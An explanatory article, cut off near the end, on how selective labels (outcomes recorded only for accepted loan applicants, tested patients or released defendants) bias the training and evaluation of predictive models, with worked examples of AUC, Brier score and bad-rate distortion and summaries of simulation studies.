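# Evaluating a predictive model on data filtered by past decisions

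## How past decisions determine which outcomes are observed

Predictive models estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a borrower defaulting, a patient having a blocked artery, or a defendant missing a court date. Before an institution uses such a model, its analysts compare the model's predictions with recorded outcomes. In lending, medicine and criminal justice, those records are often systematically incomplete because an earlier decision, human or automated, determined whose outcomes anyone could observe. Machine-learning researchers call the known outcome of a case its label, and they use the term selective labels when outcomes are recorded only for cases that a past decision selected. Analysts then test the model on these filtered cases, although the institution will use it on everyone.

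### From application to training data

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of 5,000 euros. The bank takes her income, age, years in her job and existing debts from her form and credit file. It enters them into its scorecard, a model that estimates the probability of default, and the result is 8%. The bank approves anyone below 10%, so she gets the loan. If she keeps up her payments over the next two years, the bank records "good" next to the inputs from her application. If she falls behind, it records "bad". Its analysts then include her row in the training data for the next scorecard.

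Suppose the estimate had been 14% instead. The bank declines the loan and keeps her inputs on file with no outcome recorded. Even if she borrows elsewhere and repays in full, this bank will not find out.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing outcome. In some settings the outcome exists but is hidden: a patient who never has an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries, taken through a catheter) either has a blocked artery or does not. In others the outcome exists only if the applicant is accepted, since someone who is refused a loan can neither repay it nor default on it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a target that covers both situations, namely the outcome that would have followed if the decision-maker had said yes. This target is defined for every patient or applicant, whether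 or not the outcome is observed.

The blanks can easily outnumber the entries. One German bank, whose records *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyzes, received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. These 4,000 are the accepts, and their default rate is about 4%. The other 5,780 are the rejects, with inputs but no outcomes. Together they form the full population, and a new scorecard will have to score people like all 9,780 of them, since its job is to decide whom to accept. (A model with a narrower job, such as setting credit limits for existing borrowers, would face only accepts, and testing it on accepts would be perfectly sensible.)

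Missing outcomes hinder some comparisons more than others. D'Amour once consulted for a microlending company whose loan officers decided by hand. The repayment record showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no record when they had refused a loan that the model would have approved. A lender can therefore check a challenger (the model proposed to replace the present one) where it is stricter than the incumbent (the model or process that made the past decisions). The lender cannot check the additional loans that the challenger would approve, which are often the commercial reason for building it.

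### Why cross-validation cannot reveal the problem

Cross-validation is the standard way to test a model on data that it did not learn from. The analyst randomly splits the labelled cases into, say, ten equal parts called folds, trains the model on nine, and tests it on the tenth. The analyst repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then averages the ten results to estimate performance. With the German bank's 4,000 accepted applicants, each round would train on 3,600 people and test on 400, of whom about 17 defaulted.

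Cross-validation guards well against a model that has memorized its training data, but it offers no protection against the filter, because every fold comes from the same pool of accepted cases. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explicitly assume that the labelled cases and the future test case come from the same distribution. They prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from that population, rather than the error of the particular model in hand. Both errors refer to the population that supplied the data. For a lender, that population is the applicants the old policy would accept, and the estimate may be quite accurate for future applicants of this kind.

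Collecting more accepted applicants or repeating cross-validation only narrows the uncertainty about the model's error on accepted applicants. The usual confidence intervals can be too narrow even for that error. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, which involved no filtering, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. A single train-test split, like cross-validation, doesn't measure error on rejected applicants. Data from another bank may not help either, because that bank has also rejected applicants.

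### What the common metrics measure

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks riskier cases above safer ones. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counted as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Because only the order matters, dividing all the predicted probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

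A bank that sets interest rates or loss reserves from predicted default probabilities needs those probabilities to be accurate. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the applicants given a 10% risk default. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Among 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumors than its predicted probabilities implied.

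The Brier score is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it to gauge the calibration of credit scorecards. Van Calster and colleagues class it as a measure of overall performance, which is the safer reading because the score mixes ranking with calibration. It also depends on how common the event is. If a share p of cases has the event, a model that predicts p for everyone scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the cases are positive and 0.0475 when one in twenty is. A Brier score of 0.05 would therefore be excellent in the first population but slightly worse than predicting p for everyone in the second.

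Some institutions can act on only a fixed number of cases. Top-fraction precision is the share of correct picks among the fraction the model ranks highest, often the top tenth. For example, if a hospital can catheterize only a tenth of the patients who arrive with chest pain and follows the model's ranking, top-fraction precision is the share of those catheterized who turn out to have a blockage.

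To judge a model on the applicants it ranks as safest, a lender can use the bad rate among accepts, which is the default rate among the applicants the model would approve at a given acceptance rate. Kozodoi and colleagues average it over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%, the range that reflects past policy at Monedo, the company whose Spanish micro-loans they study. The "accepts" are the people the model under test would approve, so they may include people the old filter turned away.

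All five metrics need an outcome for each case in the calculation. Rejected cases have no observed outcomes, so evaluators usually compute the metrics on accepted cases alone, which is called accepted-only evaluation. How much the result differs from the full-population value, and in which direction, depends on the metric.

### Three kinds of missing outcome

The reason the outcomes are missing also matters. Statisticians distinguish three cases. X denotes the model's inputs, Y the outcome, and A acceptance.

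Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if acceptance is independent of both the inputs and the outcome, so that P(A | X, Y) = P(A). Bank lending does not normally meet this condition, but it would if a bank approved applicants by lottery. The accepted applicants would then be a random sample of everyone who applied.

Outcomes are *missing at random* if acceptance (A) may depend on the inputs (X) but, once these are known, does not depend on the outcome (Y): P(A | X, Y) = P(A | X). Despite the name, the decision may involve no chance at all. For example, outcomes are missing at random when a bank always follows its scorecard and keeps all the scorecard's inputs on file. The bank rejects applicants who look riskier, but it treats applicants with identical inputs the same way.

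Outcomes are *missing not at random* if acceptance is still related to the outcome after accounting for the model's inputs. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a County Court Judgment, an English court's order to pay a debt. Staff may reject an applicant with such a judgment even though the scorecard would approve them, and the judgment may not be among the model's inputs. For example, of 100 applicants who look identical to the model, twenty might have a judgment against them and would default 40% of the time, while the other eighty would default 10% of the time. If the bank lends only to the eighty, its records show a 10% default rate for people with these inputs, but the rate for all 100 is 16%. Statisticians call this unobserved confounding, because the judgment influenced the decision and bears on the outcome but the model does not have it. It can also arise without staff overriding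 the scorecard, for instance when privacy rules force a bank to drop an input that its previous scorecard used.

In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) traced the first definition of missing at random to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin, which did not mention missing completely at random. They also found that later authors used "missing at random" in two senses. The first concerns the pattern of missing values that occurred, and the second concerns every pattern that could have occurred. The definitions above use the second, broader sense.

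In practice it is hard to tell which case applies. *The price of a weak shadow variable* calls the German bank's missing outcomes "nonignorable by construction", meaning not missing at random, because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. That alone does not make them nonignorable. The bank judged applicants with a scorecard built from 13 characteristics, and if an analyst has all 13 and nothing else influenced the decisions, the outcomes are missing at random however strict the cutoff was. The accepted applicants' records cannot show whether anything else influenced the decisions, because checking this would require the rejected applicants' outcomes.

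Even when outcomes are missing at random, an analyst may be unable to estimate the rejects' risk. Inferring it from similar accepts requires overlap, which means that every kind of case had some chance of acceptance. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released murder defendants to learn from. A scorecard with a fixed cutoff is the clearest example of outcomes missing at random, but it also violates overlap because it leaves no accepts above the cutoff.

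### The same pattern in other fields, under other names

Like banks, judges, doctors and officials routinely produce selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes how doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, with an invasive test that they give only to selected patients. An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. The data show whether a child later entered out-of-home care only for calls that a worker chose to investigate. Tax authorities find understated income only in the returns they audit, fraud teams confirm fraud only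 in the claims they investigate, and content moderators label only the posts that someone flagged for review.

Sometimes the data don't show which outcomes are missing. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study medical data in which patients without a test result count as healthy. The dataset looks complete because every patient has a label, but some of the patients labeled healthy are sick and were never tested.

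Researchers in different fields encountered the problem separately and named different parts of it. In medicine, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes wrote in 1983 about what is now called verification bias, the error in a test's estimated accuracy when only some patients go on to the definitive examination. For example, if doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen exceeds 4 nanograms per milliliter, they learn little about cancer in men below that level. In credit scoring, the term reject inference covers remedies that use rejected applicants, usually by guessing their outcomes, to train or assess a scorecard. The name selective labels comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used bail as their main example and asked how to compare an algorithm with the judges whose decisions had produced the data.

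### Effects on training and on evaluation

Filtering by past decisions can cause harm at two points, which the literature often treats together. One is training. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that a model trained on selected cases estimates the risk of an outcome among people with given inputs whom a past decision-maker selected, P(Y | X, A = 1), rather than among all people with those inputs, P(Y | X). In the court-judgment example, this is the difference between 10% and 16%.

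If outcomes are missing at random, the two quantities are equal wherever there is overlap, and training on accepted applicants alone may do little harm. Kozodoi and colleagues note that logistic regression, the traditional scorecard method, needs no correction in that case.

Filtering by past decisions can distort evaluation even when the model has been trained perfectly. Suppose half of all applicants have a true default risk of 10% and half a risk of 40%, and a model assigns each of them exactly the right probability. By the formula p(1 − p), its Brier score is 0.09 on the low-risk half and 0.24 on the high-risk half, or 0.165 on the full population. If nine in ten accepted applicants are low-risk, the same model scores 0.105 on them. The scores differ only because the accepted applicants are a different mix of people, so an analyst who expects 0.105 after deployment will underestimate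 the model's Brier score.

The two effects also interact, because if a model has learned something false about rejects, testing it on data without rejects will not reveal the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues demonstrated this on a partly artificial version of the hotline data. They counted a call as screened out, and as a true negative, unless its estimated chance of investigation was above 90%. The model trained only on investigated calls did badly over part of its range, but this was visible only when the test set also included calls that were almost certain to be screened out.

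## What the filter does to each metric

In this invented example, we know every applicant's outcome, so we can calculate how far the filter moves each metric. A bank's scorecard sorts 1,000 loan applicants into three risk bands. If all of them got loans, 10% of the 400 low-risk applicants, 30% of the 300 medium-risk applicants and 70% of the 300 high-risk applicants would default. The bank accepts the low and medium bands and rejects the high band.

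| Band | Applicants | Would default | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 40 | 360 | Accept |
| Medium | 300 | 90 | 210 | Accept |
| High | 300 | 210 | 90 | Reject |

An analyst tests a model that gives each applicant the correct probability for their band. The bank based its decisions only on band, so the outcomes are missing at random. Any difference between the model's results on the 700 accepted applicants and on all 1,000 therefore comes from the filter alone.

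| Measure | Accepts | Everyone | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.79 | Looks worse |
| Brier score | 0.141 | 0.162 | Looks better |
| Default rate | 18.6% | 34% | Looks better |
| Good loans in the safest-ranked half | 90% | 86% | Looks better |
| Defaulters in the riskiest-ranked tenth | 30% | 70% | Looks worse |

The default rate is 130/700 = 0.186 among accepts and 340/1,000 = 0.34 among all applicants. The Brier score in each band is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the low band and 0.21 for the other two. The average over accepts is (400 × 0.09 + 300 × 0.21) / 700 = 0.141. Adding the 300 high-risk applicants at 0.21 each raises the average to 0.162.

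The Brier score would move the other way if the rejects were easier to predict. If 95% of the high band defaulted, that band would contribute only 0.0475 per person, and the score for everyone would be 0.113, better than the accepts' 0.141. A lower score on accepts also doesn't mean the model is more useful there. Predicting the accepts' average default rate, 18.6%, for each of them would score 0.151, and the model improves on that by only 6%. Among all applicants, at the original default rates, predicting the average scores 0.224, and the model improves on that by 28%.

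The safest half of the accepts is 350 people, all from the low band, so 90% of them repay. The safest half of all applicants is 500 people, made up of the whole low band and 100 people from the medium band, and 86% of them repay. A bank that plans to approve half its applicants and estimates the bad rate from its accepts will expect 10% and get 14%.

### Why the AUC is lower among accepts

The accepts yield 130 × 570 = 74,100 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The model correctly ranks the 32,400 pairs that match a medium-risk defaulter with a low-risk repayer, and incorrectly ranks the 8,400 that match a low-risk defaulter with a medium-risk repayer. In each of the other 33,300 pairs, both borrowers are in the same band, so the pair is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is (32,400 + 16,650) / 74,100 = 0.66.

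All 1,000 applicants yield 340 × 660 = 224,400 pairs, and the filter divides them into four groups.

| Defaulter | Repayer | Pairs | Share of all pairs | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | 74,100 | 33% | 0.66 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 18,900 | 8% | 0.50 |
| Rejected | Accepted | 119,700 | 53% | 1.00 |
| Accepted | Rejected | 11,700 | 5% | 0.00 |

The full-population AUC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares:

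AUC = 0.33 × 0.66 + 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.00 ≈ 0.79

This split applies to any model and any filter, though the weights and the four AUCs change. Accepted-only data contain only the pairs in the top row, a third of the total. They leave out the 119,700 easy pairs, in which a rejected defaulter is paired with an accepted repayer. They also leave out 11,700 pairs that the model gets wrong, about a tenth as many, because the odds of default are about ten times higher among rejects (210 to 90) than among accepts (130 to 570). The better the old filter was at separating good risks from bad, the larger this ratio is, and the more an accepted-only AUC understates the performance of a model that broadly agrees with the filter.

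### When the AUC errs the other way

The AUC on accepts is too high whenever the three missing groups have a lower average AUC than the accepted pairs. In the example, the missing groups average 0.86 and the accepted pairs 0.66, so the AUC on accepts is too low.

Filtering out the ambiguous cases can reverse the error. If outcomes were available only for the low and high bands, the AUC on the observed cases would be 0.82, higher than the true 0.79. No lender would choose such a policy, but records in other fields can lack the middle cases in this way. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated both kinds of filter with 10,000 cases and a model that output each case's true probability. The model's AUC was 0.84 on all cases. On the observed cases, it fell to 0.68 when the filter favored predicted risks near 50% and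 rose to 0.91 when the filter favored clear-cut cases.

The AUC on accepts can also be too high if the model is wrong about rejects. If the model scored the low and medium bands correctly but scored the high band as the safest, its AUC would still be 0.66 on accepts but only 0.31 on everyone, which is worse than guessing. Kozodoi and colleagues write that evaluation on accepts will overestimate a scorecard's performance. For the AUC, whether this happens depends on how badly the scorecard handles the applicants it never learned from. In the example, the AUC on accepts is too low when the model is right about everyone.

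Finally, a filter can leave the AUC unchanged but distort calibration and precision. If the bank accepted all 1,000 applicants but a clerk lost the files of a random half of the defaulters, the remaining defaulters and the repayers would each be spread over the three bands as before. The AUC compares these two distributions, so it would stay at 0.79. But the recorded default rate in the medium band would be 45 of 255, or 18%, and a model that correctly predicts 30% would seem to overestimate the risk. Corbin and colleagues found the same pattern when they made selection depend on the outcome alone. The AUC stayed at 0.84, but the measured precision among cases the model flagged changed from its true value of 0.75 to 0.61 when the filter favored negatives and 0.86 when it favored positives.

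### Looking for risky cases instead of safe ones

A lender wants the safest applicants, but a fraud team or a hospital usually wants the riskiest cases, and filtering can change precision in that top fraction a lot. The riskiest tenth of the accepts is 70 people from the medium band, of whom 30% default. The riskiest tenth of all applicants is 100 people from the high band, of whom 70% default. An analyst with only the accepts would conclude that seven in ten people the model flags are false alarms, when the true figure is three in ten.

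Hospitals tend to filter in the opposite direction, because doctors test the patients who worry them. If the three bands were patients at risk of a blocked artery and doctors tested only the medium and high bands, the riskiest half of the tested patients would all come from the high band, and 70% of them would have a blockage. The riskiest half of all patients would also include 200 from the medium band, which would lower the figure to 54%. Top-fraction precision therefore tends to be too high when the filter keeps the end of the ranking that the institution cares about, and too low when the filter removes it.

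### Comparing an incumbent with a challenger

The filter can bias a comparison between two models even when both are evaluated on the same filtered data. *Selection bias in credit scorecard evaluation* (Hand and Adams, 2014) examines how accepting customers with one scorecard biases comparisons between scorecards, and the example of the 1,000 applicants shows why this can happen.

The bank's old yes-or-no rule can be treated as a crude incumbent model that gives all accepted applicants one score and all rejected applicants a higher one. Its AUC is 0.74 among all applicants but exactly 0.50 among accepted ones, because they all tie. The challenger, the three-band model, has an AUC of 0.79 among all applicants and 0.66 among accepted ones. The analyst, who sees only accepted applicants, therefore measures a lead of 0.16 when the real lead is 0.05. An incumbent with finer scores would lose less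 AUC, but for the same reason, because the filter cuts off part of the incumbent's own range of scores, while a challenger that relies on other information keeps more of its range.

In *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, Hand (2004) objects to the Gini coefficient itself, which lenders often report and which equals twice the AUC minus one, because it can rise while losses grow. In his example, 10% of applicants are bad risks and the bank accepts scores above zero. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0.5 for repayers and −0.5 for defaulters. Among accepted applicants, the Gini coefficient is 0.32 and 4.7% of them default. If the defaulters' scores instead center on −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, more defaulters pass the cutoff and the default rate among accepted applicants rises to 5.3%. But the defaulters who pass now score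 just above the cutoff, below most of the accepted repayers, so the Gini coefficient nearly doubles, to 0.63.

Hand concludes that a lender should judge an application scorecard by its bad rate among accepts. This works well for the scorecard in use, because the lender observes the outcome of everyone it accepts. If a challenger would accept some applicants the current scorecard rejected, the lender can't fully calculate the challenger's bad rate, because it doesn't have outcomes for those applicants.

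### A model can transfer when its metrics do not

So far the model has been right about every band, and an analyst with only the 700 accepts could have learned part of this. The accepts default at 10% in the low band and 30% in the medium band, and both rates hold for future applicants in those bands because the bank decided by band alone. For the same reason, calibration measured on the accepts in each of these bands also holds for future applicants in that band. In the simulations by Corbin and colleagues, calibration plots stayed correct when selection depended only on the inputs, although they became less precise where the filter had removed most of the cases.

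The metrics don't carry over to the unfiltered population, because they also depend on how many people are in each band, which the filter changes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) discusses training and evaluating on accepts alone, known in credit scoring as the "known good-bad" approach, and warns that such an evaluation can be highly misleading, particularly for comparing predictions across protected groups. If the filter has changed only the mix of people, an analyst can sometimes correct the metric by giving more weight to the kinds of accepts that the filter made scarce.

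Reweighting cannot help with the high band, which has no accepted cases to weight. In slides from an earlier talk of the same title, Hand and Adams (2011) call such gaps "holes" in the data space. A model's predictions inside a hole depend on the functional form its designer chose.

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of default are a straight-line function of the inputs. Here the input is the band, numbered 1, 2 or 3, and the model is fitted to the accepts. The odds of default are 1 to 9 in the low band and 3 to 7 in the medium band, so each step up multiplies them by about 3.9. One more step, to band 3, gives odds of 1.65 to 1, or a default probability of 62%. The true probability is 70%, so the estimate is close but 8 percentage points too low.

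A decision tree instead divides the inputs into regions and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. Its riskiest region contains the medium band. The high band falls into the same region because the training data has no high-band cases from which the tree could learn to separate the two. The tree therefore predicts a 30% default rate for people in the high band, who default 70% of the time.

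| | AUC, accepts | AUC, everyone | Brier, accepts | Brier, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.141 | 0.164 |
| Decision tree | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.141 | 0.210 |

The two models make identical predictions for every accept, so they score the same on any metric computed only on accepts. The regression did better because risk happened to keep rising at nearly the same pace beyond the cutoff. If risk had leveled off at 30%, the tree would have been exactly right and the regression badly wrong. So where there are no accepts, the claim that logistic regression needs no correction when outcomes are missing at random is true only if the straight line continues into the rejected region, which can't be checked from the accepts' records. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise note that what a model learns about a group that was never observed is extrapolation and may be wrong.

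Lenders still have a good reason to use flexible models. Kozodoi and colleagues cite evidence that methods such as XGB, which combines many decision trees, predict better in credit scoring. A flexible model can follow the data closely, but no assumed shape constrains it where there are no data, so small chance patterns in the data near the cutoff can determine its predictions for thousands of rejects.

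### When officers know something the model does not

In a variation of this example, loan officers review the medium band by hand. Of its 300 applicants, 150 have a warning sign that is not among the model's inputs. Their default rate is 50%, compared with 10% for the other 150. The officers reject everyone with a warning sign and accept the rest. The bank still accepts the whole low band and rejects the whole high band.

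There are now 550 accepts, 400 low-risk and 150 medium-risk, and both groups default at 10%. A model trained on them predicts 10% for both bands. It is perfectly calibrated on the accepts, with 55 defaults predicted and 55 observed, and cross-validation would confirm this. But 30% of all medium-risk applicants would default if accepted. If the bank replaces the officers with the model and approves everyone with a predicted risk of 10%, it will accept the entire medium-risk band and get 90 defaults there instead of the predicted 30.

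On accepted applicants alone, this model even appears better than the correct one. The correct model's 30% prediction for the medium band looks three times too high, because only 10% of the accepted medium-risk applicants default. Its AUC on the accepted applicants is 0.50, because those in the medium band default no more often than those in the low band. Its Brier score on them is 0.101, worse than the wrong model's 0.090. Among all 700 low- and medium-risk applicants, the correct model has the better Brier score, at 0.141 compared with 0.159.

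Corbin and colleagues note that a model fitted to selected data can look well calibrated when it is not. They also conclude that the AUC is unaffected when outcomes are missing not at random, but in their simulations selection depended only on the outcome, as it did with the clerk who lost files. Officers don't know the outcome, so they act on clues about it, and only in some bands, which changes how the bands compare. Here the AUC of a good model fell from 0.79 to 0.50.

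The damage is worse if stricter officers accept only the 100 safest applicants in the medium band, who default 5% of the time. Accepted medium-risk applicants then default less often than accepted low-risk ones, so a logistic regression extends the downward trend and predicts a default rate of about 2% for the high band, where the true rate is 70%. The model's AUC on accepted applicants is 0.55, which looks weak but harmless. Its AUC on all applicants is only 0.21, because it ranks the three bands in reverse order of risk.

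### How selection on two factors reverses a correlation

Researchers who study university admissions have argued about this kind of reversal for decades. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) describes one such dispute at the University of Oregon. A formula based on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 with later faculty ratings of 111 psychology graduate students. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, based on the 23 students with comparable ratings. A dean dismissed the difference, writing that both correlations amounted to nothing.

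Dawes replied in part that such studies can include only the students whom a department accepted. He had made this argument in *Science* in 1975, and it has two parts. The first is restricted range. If nearly everyone admitted has a high score, the remaining differences are too small to explain much. The second is "a negative covariance structure between predictors," meaning that admitted students who are weak on one criterion tend to be strong on another.

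Four hundred invented applicants make the second part clearer. Test scores and grades are unrelated among them, and grades matter more for success.

| Test score | Grades | Applicants | Would succeed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 100 | 10% | Reject |
| High | Low | 100 | 20% | Admit |
| Low | High | 100 | 60% | Admit |
| High | High | 100 | 70% | Admit |

Among all applicants, 45% of those with high test scores would succeed, compared with 35% of those with low scores, so the test is mildly useful. The department admits anyone with high grades or a high test score. Every admitted student with a low test score therefore has high grades, but only half of those with high test scores do. Among admitted students, 60% of low scorers succeed, compared with 45% of high scorers, so in a study of only these students, high test scores would predict a lower chance of success.

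The reversal disappears if the analyst can also account for grades. Among admitted students with high grades, 70% of high scorers and 60% of low scorers succeed, which is the correct ten-point advantage. The distortion arises when the analysis omits a factor that influenced selection, which is also why the loan officers' private warnings are so harmful to the evaluation.

Dawes's argument also applies to the comparison at Oregon. The committee chose the students by its own judgments, so the filter probably narrowed the range of those judgments more than the range of the formula's scores. The committee was in the same position as the incumbent scorecard, so its 0.19 may understate its skill more than the 0.38 understates the formula's.

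*A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) gives an example from basketball. Among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, height had no significant correlation with points scored or with a measure of overall contribution. Height helps in basketball, but short players reach the NBA only if they are exceptional at almost everything else. Restricted range doesn't explain the lack of correlation, because the players' heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches.

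They then simulated ten million applicants to a degree program that ranked them on a test, grades, reference letters and a personal statement. In one version, the test measured something relevant and overlapped with the other criteria. When the program took the top 10%, the correlation between test scores and completing the degree among accepted students was 0.003, although their scores covered nearly 80% of the full range. In another version, the test was random noise. Its correlation with success among accepted students was negative, even when the program accepted 95% of applicants. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, had simulated two traits instead of four and similarly concluded that correlations among admitted students depend as much on how the department chose them as on what predicts success in the wider pool.

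Huber and colleagues infer that if a useless test should show a negative correlation among admitted students, then finding no correlation is evidence that the test works. This is sound under their assumptions, but it requires that committees trade test scores off against other strengths. If a committee ignored the test, a useless test would show no correlation. Huber and colleagues also caution that pooling programs can hide the effect, because richer programs may attract higher scorers and help more of them finish.

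Schubert and colleagues derive the medical version with Bayes' rule. Some heart disease leaves no trace on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but causes symptoms that prompt a doctor to order the definitive test. Among patients with a given ECG, the odds that a tested patient has this invisible disease are

odds before testing × (chance of testing with the disease) / (chance of testing without it).

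This example uses the testing rates from their simulation and assumes that 10% of patients have the invisible disease, regardless of their ECG. At the most alarming end of the ECG scale, doctors test 90% of patients with or without the disease, so 10% of the tested patients have it, the same share as among all patients. At the most normal end, doctors test 81.5% of patients who have the disease and 13.5% of those who don't, a ratio of about six. As a result, 40% of the tested patients with these normal ECGs have the disease, compared with about 2% of the untested patients with equally normal ECGs.

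A model trained on the tested patients will therefore learn that a normal ECG is a sign of this disease, although the ECG carries no information about it. The simulation also includes disease that the ECG does reveal. Among patients without the first disease, it affects 5% of those with the most normal ECG and 35% of those with the most alarming one. The total risk among tested patients is 43% with the most normal ECG and 41.5% with the most alarming one. Among all patients, the figures are 14.5% and 41.5%. The model would therefore rank the two groups in the wrong order. Schubert and colleagues found the same error in models trained on real heart patients when the models scored people whom doctors had not tested.

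## Simulations in which every outcome is known

In a simulation, researchers generate an outcome for every applicant and hide the outcomes of rejected applicants from the simulated lender. They can then score a model on the accepted applicants, as the lender would, and again on all applicants. The difference between the two scores is the exact error of accepted-only evaluation in that simulation. It depends on the researchers' assumptions about how many applicants default, how much good and bad risks resemble each other, and how the lender chooses between them, so it applies only to the simulated population.

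### A lender that learns from its own accepts

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that keeps retraining its scorecard on the people it has accepted, a cycle they call the acceptance loop. They gave each applicant two inputs that help predict default and two that are noise. They drew the informative inputs from overlapping Gaussian clusters, centered on (0, 0) and (1, 1) for good risks and on (2, 1) and (3, 2) for bad risks. Seventy percent of applicants are bad risks.

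The lender starts with 100 applicants and no repayment records, so it ranks them by their most informative input, which stands in for a credit bureau score. It accepts the top 15, observes whether they repay, and trains an XGB scorecard on those outcomes. In each later round, 100 new applicants arrive, and the lender accepts the 15 that its scorecard ranks safest, adds their outcomes to its records and retrains. After 500 rounds, it has repayment records for about 7,500 of some 50,000 applicants.

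In every round, Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the scorecard's performance from a sample of accepted applicants, then measured its actual performance on a separate holdout of 3,000 applicants drawn from the full population. They repeated the whole simulation 100 times.

The accepted-only estimate of the bad rate was about 1.4%. On the holdout it was about 21%.

Much of this gap arises because the two figures describe different groups of applicants. The metric averages the bad rate over the safest-ranked 20% to 40% of the sample it is applied to. The accepted applicants were already the safest-looking 15%, so the safest 20% to 40% of them are roughly the safest 3% to 6% of all applicants. An estimate of 1.4% may be about right for a lender that approves one applicant in twenty, but it is much too low for one that plans to approve 20% to 40%.

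No scorecard could have achieved 1.4% at those acceptance rates. Only 30 of every 100 applicants would repay, so a lender that approves 40 must take at least 10 defaulters. Averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%, even a perfect ranking would produce a bad rate of about 7%. Kozodoi and colleagues also trained an "oracle" scorecard on accepts and rejects together, which no real lender could do, and its bad rate was about 15%. So about 7 of the 21 percentage points come from the shortage of good applicants, about 8 from the resemblance between good and bad applicants, and the remaining 6 from training on accepts alone.

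The oracle lets us compare the harm the filter does to evaluation with the harm it does to training. The table shows the average error of accepted-only evaluation next to the average loss from training on accepts. That loss is how much worse the lender's scorecard did on the holdout than the oracle. Partial AUC is the AUC computed only over cutoffs at which the lender would approve no more than a fifth of the defaulters.

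| Metric | Error of accepted-only evaluation | Loss from training on accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.192 | 0.059 |
| Partial AUC | 0.268 | 0.054 |
| Brier score | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| Bad rate among accepts | 0.196 | 0.060 |

On every metric, the filter distorted the measurement of the model's performance more than it damaged the model. The measurement error was also mostly systematic. For the bad rate, the average error was 0.196, and the root-mean-square error, which includes chance variation from run to run, was only slightly higher at 0.201. Bayesian evaluation, which adds the rejects to the test set with guessed outcomes, cut the root-mean-square error to 0.093.

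The direction of the AUC error is less clear. Kozodoi and colleagues list the bad-rate error as positive although the estimate was too low, so they either subtracted the estimate from the true value or left out the signs. If they subtracted, the AUC on accepts was too low by 0.19. That would fit the pair-counting argument, because the lender chose its accepts with earlier versions of the scorecard under test, which removed most of the easy pairs.

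Retraining improved the lender's scorecard as records accumulated, but it never performed as well as the oracle, which had stopped improving after about 100 rounds. One reason is that the records had large gaps. For one input, no accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1, although the most common values in the full population fell within that range.

A lender that watches the wrong metric may think retraining is working when it is not. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested several reject-inference methods under repeated retraining. Accuracy, the share of applicants a model classifies correctly, rose while recall, the share of defaulters it identifies, collapsed. Accuracy can mislead when defaulters are rare. If 2% of a group would default, a model that classifies everyone in it as a good risk is 98% accurate but identifies none of the defaulters.

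### Changing the acceptance rate and overriding the scorecard

The 15% acceptance rate is low, and when Kozodoi and colleagues varied it, the gap between estimated and actual performance was wider at lower rates and narrower at higher ones. This is at least partly because the estimate and the actual performance cover different slices of applicants, which become more alike as the rate rises. If the lender accepted half of all applicants, the safest 20% to 40% of those accepted would be roughly the safest 10% to 20% of everyone, closer to the group the metric is supposed to describe, and if it accepted everyone, the slices would be identical.

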